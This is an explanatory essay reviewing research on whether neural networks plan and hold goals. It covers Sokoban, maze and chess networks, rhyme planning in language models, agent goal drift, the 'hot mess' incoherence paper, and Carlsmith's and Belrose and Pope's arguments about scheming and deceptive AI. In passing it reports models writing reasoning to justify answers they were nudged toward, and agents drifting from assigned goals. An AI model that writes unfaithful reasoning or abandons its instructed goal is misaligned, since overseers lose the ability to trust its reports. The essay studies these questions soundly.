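When a level starts, some weights respond to boxes and targets by placing short pieces of path next to them. Other weights extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, favoring straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the path. This weakens a blocked path so that another can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

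In one level, the path from the target ran up to a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative numbers spread back to the last junction, and the path then took the other turn and met the path from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues ran the level again but forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a path through the wall.

Researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying parts of the plan. To test this, they erased what those channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing more channels explains part of that gap, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

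Editing the channels also changed the worker's next move as expected from their labels. Edits to the box-movement channels produced the chosen alternative move 86.3 percent of the time. Edits to the channels for the worker's own movement succeeded only 53.2 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to those channels having no effect while the worker is pushing a box.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to repair it. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, that setting trapped the plan in a loop.) The factor of 1.2 also let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares,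 when before it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15. The researchers would have been unlikely to find a repair that worked if their account of the mechanism had been wrong.

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and found the same kinds of plan channels and extension weights in all of them. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. The explanation still doesn't cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the worker by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

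### What the Sokoban network has and lacks

These studies strongly support half of the backward-reasoning claim. The network works backward from the targets, but it also works forward from the boxes, and the plan depends on the two paths meeting. The network has also learned part of a world model, even though its training method is classed as "model-free". The weights that extend a path encode where a push will send a box, and the negative numbers at walls encode which pushes are impossible.

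Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term that requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective. By now it is hard to dispute that the network searches internally, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective.

 

Some channels mark the targets, and the strength of a path works as a rough score. The training reward also penalized every step, but nothing in the plan channels records a path's length. The network usually takes short routes because short paths join up sooner. To show this, the researchers gave it a level with two half-built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and took the longer one. Its behavior therefore shows a preference for short routes that it does not represent internally, much like the early queen moves in Dennett's chess example.

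A sub-agent is also hard to find in this network. The plan is spread over most of the channels in all three layers, and every square follows the same local rules for extending and pruning paths. We can fairly call the whole network a planner, but no smaller part of it takes a goal as input and outputs a plan, as the module in Wentworth's conjecture would.

### Changing the route and changing the goal

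Bush and colleagues could also make the worker follow a plan they chose. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added activations that meant "never" to the squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the worker took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts. A similar edit made it push a box the long way round in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. Random edits of about the same size worked at most about a third of the time.

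These edits show that the decoded plan controls behavior. They don't count as retargeting, because they changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on targets.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers through mazes toward a piece of cheese. They identified 11 channels that track where the cheese is, edited them to point to other squares, and measured how likely the network became to take the path to each one. In 13-by-13 mazes, this normalized probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that they hadn't found.

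The maze network therefore partly passes the redirection test, and it stores several copies of its goal information. This supports the representation claim but doesn't show whether the network reasons backward, because a network could head for a marked square without planning backward from it.

The edited channels may represent the network's belief about where the cheese is, though, rather than its goal. If someone tricked a hungry person into thinking that the cheese was in another room, they would go there, but we would say that their belief had changed and their goal had not. To change the network's goal in the stricter sense, researchers would have to make it use its maze-solving skills to reach something other than cheese.

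### Looking ahead in chess

The inputs to the tree, Sokoban and maze networks all mark the goal. A chess position doesn't, so if a chess network aims at checkmate, that aim has to come from its weights.

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that uses a network to suggest moves and a separate search program to explore where they lead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a separate item. Even alone, it is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

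Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has no good reason to give up the knight, so the researchers looked for signs of the rook move in the network's activations before it had chosen the knight move.

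For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original one, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square of the later move (h4 in the example) lowered the network's chance of playing the correct move far more than copying those for most other squares. In the tenth layer, the average effect would reduce a 50 percent chance to 13 percent. The most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role would reduce it only to about 37 percent.

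They also found a single attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of that head's numbers to zero was enough to cut a 50 percent chance to 18 percent or less. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe could predict the square of the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

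Jenner and colleagues describe that head as moving information "backward in time", but this doesn't have to mean backward chaining, because a forward search also has to bring what it finds back to the present decision. Nothing in these experiments shows the network starting from checkmate and working out what would have to come before it. They are good evidence that the network looks ahead to a future move and its consequences, but they don't show how it arrived at that move.

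Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect further ahead and found that the network's activations contain information about the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. In 609 positions where the network did not clearly favor either of two good lines of play, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network compares lines rather than following just one.

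The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate was near. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head mattered much. Cruz concludes that these methods can't settle whether the network is planning or doing very sophisticated pattern matching. Testing the network on chess with slightly different rules would help, since memorized patterns should carry over less well than a general way of looking ahead.

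Jenner and colleagues deliberately picked positions that seemed to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. Trees and Sokoban levels also reward planning. These studies therefore show that training can produce planning that nobody built in, but not how often it does.

### Chess without search

Another chess result seems to point the other way. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess "without using explicit search".

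The network can't have done this by memorizing positions, since new games soon reach boards that nobody has seen. It completely solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 percent of which started from boards in the training data. Stockfish, which uses search, solved 99.8 percent.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence of look-ahead in Leela. "Without explicit search" means only that no program outside the network explores future positions, which was also true of Leela's network when Jenner and colleagues tested it. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine their network's activations to see whether it looks ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so both may look ahead.

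Ruoss and colleagues found that depth helps, up to a point. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of weights, those with 4 layers solved 40.5 percent of puzzles, those with 8 solved 79.5 percent, and those with 16 solved 81.3 percent. Doubling the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain. A network that looks ahead step by step would need a certain number of layers, as the tree network does, but so would networks doing many other kinds of computation.

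Search played a large part in training both networks. Leela's network learned to match the results of a search program, and the other learned from Stockfish estimates that took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Either network could have learned only the results of these searches, but Leela's seems to have learned some of the search process as well.

In completely winning positions, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes fails to make progress toward checkmate, which looks very unlike planning. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100 percent, so nothing in its training favors a mate in three moves over a mate in five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning line and switch to another on the next move, occasionally until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in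 such cases. A Sokoban network avoids this problem by carrying its plan over from one move to the next.

### Solutions that don't reach the board

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, updated 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found many cases where a planning mechanism in the chess network Leela doesn't control the network's move. They fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that selects moves, to see which move it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. Some of these winning moves were immediate checkmates.

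Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of them and found the same signs of future moves, with somewhat smaller effects. A separate output of the network, which estimates who is winning, also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose in 97 percent of cases.

About 87 percent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the activations in one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had gotten wrong. A flaw in the training objective wouldn't explain the failures, because the search that supplied Leela's training targets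 would have put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move in these positions.

The shift may have helped partly by making the network more aggressive. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so a more aggressive network would do better at them even without making better use of look-ahead. In a broader set of puzzles, the network with the shift also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 that it had previously gotten right. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly how the preference for safety works.

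Still, the result counts against the unity claim, at least for this network. A unified planner would act on the best plan it found, but Leela's network can find a winning line and then play a safer move out of something like habit. Similarly, the overtrained rats seem to have kept the link between pressing and food after it stopped controlling their behavior. Someone who found only the look-ahead mechanism in Leela would predict the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

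## Where language models hold their goals and plans

The Sokoban and chess networks can hold a plan only in their activations. A language model can also hold one in text, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs through all its layers once for each token. A plan could therefore be in the activations of a single run, in the reasoning the model has written so far, or in the files of an *agent program*, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and stores instructions, task lists and results between calls.

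Evidence about one of these levels is only weak evidence about the others. For example, an agent could work through a task list for days even if its model never planned more than a few words ahead in any single run.

### An ending chosen before the line

Rhyme is useful for studying single runs because the last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense, which is easier to arrange if the writer picks it early. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing its last word to fit the rhyme.

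To study the model's computation, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce much of it with 30 million units called *features*, which often correspond to a recognizable concept such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for two possible final words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a feature for "green" found in another poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to the injected word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word ("rabbit" or "green") 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried the injection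 at each position in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

The middle of the line matters more than the end for the claim that the model reasons backward. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared too. So the ending came first and helped to select the words before it. This is reasoning from a goal to a means, but it goes back only one step, from an ending to a kind of phrase that suits it, whereas the network that finds paths through trees works back from its goal edge by edge.

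This evidence supports the representation claim. The injected word redirected the model's ordinary skill at writing lines, which is retargeting, though only for one line.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer their examples to show that such mechanisms exist, not to measure how common they are.

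### Which models plan their rhymes

Studies of openly available models disagree about how common this is, partly because they test for different things. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

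Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on openings like "Someone who handles financial records is". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so a model has to select "accountant" before it has a basis for choosing "an". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The two in between often failed to write "an", but they had features for the planned word. When the researchers multiplied the strength of those features by five, the models chose "an" far more often.

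In couplets, the same models planned much less. The largest rhymed about 60 percent of the time, usually by a method closer to improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features for a different sound at the end of the first line, which changed the rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets for the larger models. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old lines did. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found forward planning but little sign of backward planning, apart from a few features that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

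Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took a model's average activations on first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position in a new poem. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The rest of the line changed too. For example, the 9-billion-weight model Gemma 2 originally continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but wrote "bathed in a golden light" when steered toward words like "light".

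A changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. In most of these models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, where it in effect makes the model misread the word it has to rhyme with. A model that did not plan, and only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme, would also produce the changed rhyme.

Their better evidence comes from a test in which they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the chosen word fit the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the second line must have made a rhyming word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line when they tested the middle, which may have hidden a weak effect of this kind.

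Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a model represents with what it uses, in 14 models from three families with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next word. They then replaced the line-break activations in every layer with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme 67 percent of the time in Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights, but at most 7 percent of the time in each of the other 13 models, where the rhyme still depended on the rhyming word itself.

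In the one model that used the line break, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme to it from the end of the first line. They used only five pairs of poems, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap between 67 and 7 percent is too large for that to matter. Decoding alone can be badly misleading, since a researcher using only a probe would have credited several models with a plan at the line break that had almost no effect on their output.

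Size isn't the whole explanation. The 70-billion-weight Llama model made no use of the line break, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 by intervening there. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a still smaller Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, improvises when writing the kind of poem that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned.

### How far ahead a single run looks

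Looking ahead is unusually useful for writing couplets. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and by the eighth token they did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

Models show a similar limit in written reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), researchers probed models partway through their reasoning to predict later tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy exceeded 50 percent only for the next two steps. The probes predicted further ahead on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The researchers found no sign of a precise plan for the whole solution early in the reasoning.

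How far ahead a language model's activations carry information depends heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained either on an artificial grammar or on finding paths. Before the first word of output, the grammar models' activations carried information mainly about the next few tokens. The path-finding models' activations also carried a fairly large amount of information about later tokens, as we would expect if a wrong first turn can spoil the rest of the path.

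How well a model's activations predict its later output also depends on how much it has already written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested two models that generated long series of random samples, and measured how much of the variation in later outputs could be predicted from the activations. Predictions were much worse for outputs further ahead. But as a model's output accumulated, the predictable share rose to nearly 80 percent for one model and almost 100 percent for the other.

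Hanna and Ameisen explain why that rise may not reflect better planning. When a model writes "0, 2, 4, 6", a probe could predict what comes next, even though counting in twos doesn't require a plan. Long outputs may become more predictable just because the model has fallen into a pattern.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why models rarely look far ahead. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", it is still given "an" from the text and can continue from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. The models in these rhyme experiments all date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiments don't show how much that pressure has affected newer models.

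### Plans in plain text

A model that plans only a few words ahead can still make a long plan by writing it down. Asked to get someone to an airport by nine, it might write that the last suitable train leaves at 8:10, that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes, and that the person must therefore leave by 7:50. This is the backward reasoning Aristotle describes, but it doesn't require a part of the network that reasons backward. Each run of the network only has to produce a sensible next word, given the goal and the steps already written. The transformer that writes out a path from goal to root before reversing it does this with only a single layer.

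The words "at the airport by nine" in a model's text are an explicit goal representation if they help determine what the model does next. They are stored outside the weights, so anyone who can edit the text can replace them with "by noon". But they have no effect unless the weights make the model pursue goals it reads. Training can therefore give a model a general readiness to pursue written goals, while the particular goal depends on the text.

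It is harder to establish whether the written steps produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then explain how it had done so. It described the method children learn at school, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Inside the model, one set of features had represented the sum as about 92 and another had represented its last digit as 5, and together they gave 95. This shows that a model can describe steps it didn't take, although the model wrote the explanation after the answer, so we shouldn't expect the explanation to have caused it.

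Reasoning that comes before the answer can be just as misleading. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, compares this with the rhymes. In the commenter's reading of a math example, Claude decides what number the calculation should produce and then finds steps that lead to it.

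A model that chose its written steps to reach a number it already had would be planning backward, but the steps would be a product of that planning. A reader who took them for the plan itself would mistakenly think the model was trying to solve the problem.

There is also some evidence that written reasoning helps models reach their answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that models did better on hard science questions with a larger reasoning budget. This isn't conclusive, because writing more text also means more computation, which could improve answers regardless of the text's content. The lack of an early plan reported in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* is more suggestive. If a model's activations don't contain the whole solution at the start, the later steps have to depend on something that appears along the way, most likely the steps already written.

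The direct test would be to edit the model's written plan partway through and see whether its actions change. For example, someone could change "take the 8:10 train" to "take the 7:40 train" and see which ticket the model buys. If it buys the 7:40 ticket, it is following the written step. If it buys the 8:10 ticket without remarking on the change, the decision came from somewhere else. Editing text is much easier than editing activations, because researchers don't first have to find the plan or work out how to read it. A single edit wouldn't answer the question for every task, because a model may need its notes for a long calculation and ignore them for an easy one.

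### Goals that have to last

An agent program extends this arrangement over many calls. On each call, the program sends the model its instructions, the task list and some recent results, and the model replies with an action. The program carries out the action, records what happened and calls the model again. The model's activations need not carry over between calls, so the agent keeps the same goal from day to day mostly through text in the program's files. The model has to work out the next step from that text again on each call.

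A goal can therefore remain word for word in the instructions while losing its influence on what the agent does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this problem, which they call *goal drift*, in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They measured how far an agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline, both when the environment contained competing goals and when the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to an end. For example, an agent that had to earn money before it could start its real assignment might just keep earning money.

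Every agent tested drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Experiments that varied the setup to find the cause gave evidence that agents become more prone to copy patterns as their context grows. This looks like the overtrained rats' lever-pressing, but the agent's habit forms much faster because a long record of its own past actions can produce it without any change to the weights.

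A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* (2026), acknowledges the original code. It also cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models manage a simulated vending machine over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. These failures don't by themselves show that the goal was the problem, because an agent could still be trying to make money but doing it very badly.

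In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to separate a model's goal-directedness from its capabilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities for the goal it was assigned. In an invented example, an agent can measure blocks correctly 90 percent of the time and stack them correctly 80 percent of the time when each is the whole task. If the two abilities are independent, it should complete a task that needs both about 72 percent of the time. If it succeeds only 40 percent of the time because it often skips the measuring, it isn't fully using its capabilities. On four main tasks that required models to combine their abilities, most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

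In an earlier proposal, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) asked whether a policy is close to the best possible one for many different reward functions that each give reward only rarely. They tried this definition in toy worlds. It doesn't need a stated goal, so it can be applied to a system whose goal nobody knows. But when a language model is given one clear instruction, we know the intended goal, and it makes more sense to ask whether the model is doing all it can to achieve it.

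These measures use only behavior, so neither can show where the goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes. The researchers first checked the agent's basic abilities, then changed its environment in ways that did or didn't make the task harder, and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals could influence it. It handled changes that left the difficulty the same well, as it did goals that required an instrumental step first.

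The researchers then used probes to look for goal-relevant information in the agent's activations before and after it reasoned. This is a sensible way to connect the written reasoning with what happens in a single run, because it can reveal which information the reasoning adds. But the rhyme studies show why decoding information from activations isn't enough to establish that the agent uses it. The agent's response to irrelevant goal-like objects is stronger evidence in one respect, because it means that the instructions were not the only thing influencing its behavior.

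### Consistent errors and scattered ones

When an agent misses its goal, it may have been pursuing some other goal consistently, or it may not have been pursuing anything consistently. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the difference. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the separate results scatter around their average:

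$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model goes wrong in the same way every time. A value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. For software tasks, the researchers scored each test that the model's code passed as 1 and each that it failed as 0. The simplest case is a single test:

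| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With one test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing. The word "incoherence" is easy to misread, since the most reliable of the three agents, in the bottom row, has the highest error-incoherence. Multiple-choice questions need a more complicated formula, but the researchers report similar results with several versions of the measure.

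The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions tend to require more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

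Model size had a much less regular effect. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that were scattered stayed about the same or rose, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistent error (variance). The researchers conclude that the networks learned what to aim for faster than they learned to keep moving toward it over many steps.

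When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected mathematically, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for most models, but ordinary variation in reasoning length raised it by much more.

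Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This develops the idea of one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess". Their study also includes a survey from 2023 in which one group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

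The forum user RobertM sharply criticizes the prediction in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that a model with almost no error can still score as highly incoherent if its bias is smaller than its variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also reads the results on model size differently, noting that for Gemma 3 models the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

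Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with mostly scattered errors would still be in a much better position, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how much of the remaining error is scattered. On size, he pointed out that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear increase in scatter.

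However, one of those two is the survey, which records what people consider coherent and provides little evidence about errors in a network. The other is the small imitation task. So the result for reasoning length seems much stronger than the result for size, and Sohl-Dickstein describes the relationship with intelligence as complex.

Even the result for length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short line of reasoning may make only one answer seem plausible, while a longer one can make a case for several. The scatter would then come from the questions, not from the model becoming less coherent. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than software repairs, where longer attempts showed the same pattern.

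A more basic problem is that consistent errors needn't come from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers so that they could measure bias, and they don't think any of those tasks rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

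The measure also compares separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent sticks to one aim within a run. An agent that skillfully pursued a different wrong goal in each run would score as highly incoherent. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that they hadn't studied consistency within a run, which is a separate matter, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The conference abstract used just "incoherence", and a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

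*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes an experiment to test whether a goal stated early in a run still affects the agent's later decisions. An agent may fail because it loses track of something it read much earlier, because it never looked for information it needed, or because it weighed everything and still chose badly. To identify the first kind of failure, an experimenter could take a failed run and insert the goal again just before the bad decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it was still able and ready to pursue the goal, but the distant instruction had stopped affecting it. The post predicts that this kind of failure explains most scattered errors in long runs, but it doesn't report trying the experiment.

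## Whether one goal needs one coherent sub-agent

The unity claim has the least support so far of the three claims in the planner view. The tree, Sokoban and chess networks all look ahead or plan in some way, but nobody has found a part in any of them that takes in a goal and returns a plan. Results from a few small networks can't settle the question for more general systems, though, and there are reasons to expect a unified part in a system that has to do many different things.

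### A goal slot and an engine

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a picture that people often assume when they discuss AI. A system has a *goal slot*, which holds its goal, and a *goal-achieving engine*, which includes its world model, its ability to reason about means, and its other skills. If someone puts a new goal in the slot, the engine pursues it just as skillfully. Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In the *messy* kind, behavior comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is hard to say which are goals and which are skills or beliefs.

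A slot with an engine is much more than an *optimizer* as Hubinger and colleagues define it, which needs only a search and an explicit objective. A program that generates a hundred random plans and keeps the one with the best score is an optimizer, but it may have no world model and no way to improve a bad plan. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

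One reason to expect a slot and an engine is that the same engine can be reused for new goals. Carlsmith points out that people can hear about an unfamiliar task, work out how to do it, and often do a decent job on the first try. Someone who schedules trains for a living doesn't seem to need a separate faculty to plan a wedding. Wentworth gives another reason, arguing that one general search procedure takes up less of a network than a special procedure for every goal.

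A single part in charge of the goal would also keep the system consistent over time. The early steps of a long project are often useful only if the later ones follow. If one part of a system saves for a house while another spends the savings, the system won't be able to buy the house, even if both parts are very good at what they do.

But Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere between clean and messy. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Goals and skills can also be hard to separate. Suppose an animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and works alongside someone equally strong and clever who loves the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because horror is distracting and compassion makes it hard to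 push animals into cages. A clean engine would do the job equally well with either goal.

### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

Belrose and Pope think that talk of goal slots has misled people. They are responding to an argument that training will probably produce AI systems that deceive their developers, because a deceptive system could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest one needs a fairly specific goal. They think this argument assumes *goal realism*, the view that a system has one goal, picked from many possible goals, and that all its behavior follows from it. The opposing view, *goal reductionism*, is that training produces a collection of habits that different contexts activate, and a "goal" is a compact description of the result.

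*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes the more pessimistic position that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from internal states. Belrose and Pope think that an AI's goals are easy to predict, because a system that learns to imitate its training data will also pick up the goal-like patterns in that data. They grant that this doesn't settle which of several conflicting patterns the system will follow in an unfamiliar situation. This is a large gap, since a planner and a bundle of habits behave alike in familiar situations.

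Someone who wants to reduce goals to something more basic could reduce them to mechanisms rather than behavior. Belrose and Pope respond in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behavior is more fundamental than goals. But any change that matters to a bicycle's gears would also change how the bicycle moves under some conditions, and we still explain the movement by the gears.

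Their efficiency argument is better, and it comes from Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). In a fully separated system, anyone can replace the planner, the world model or the reward function without changing the other two. Amortizing the planning saves a lot of computation, and a system that learns from only one reward can also drop information about the world that doesn't affect that reward. But both savings make the system harder to redirect.

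Belrose and Pope conclude that future systems probably won't have goal slots. Millidge is more cautious, and describes full separation as one end of a trade-off curve. The best point on that curve must depend partly on how many goals the system has to serve. A goal slot is wasted on a robot that will only ever fetch keys, but it would be far more wasteful for an assistant that gets a new kind of request every minute to learn a separate set of habits for each one.

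Wentworth's reply uses one of Belrose and Pope's own examples against them. They had parodied the argument about deception by showing that similar reasoning would rule out ordinary learning. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers below 10,000. A network that has seen the sums of 992 pairs could get all of those right and give nonsense for the rest. Vastly more functions do this than add correctly, but trained networks still learn to add.

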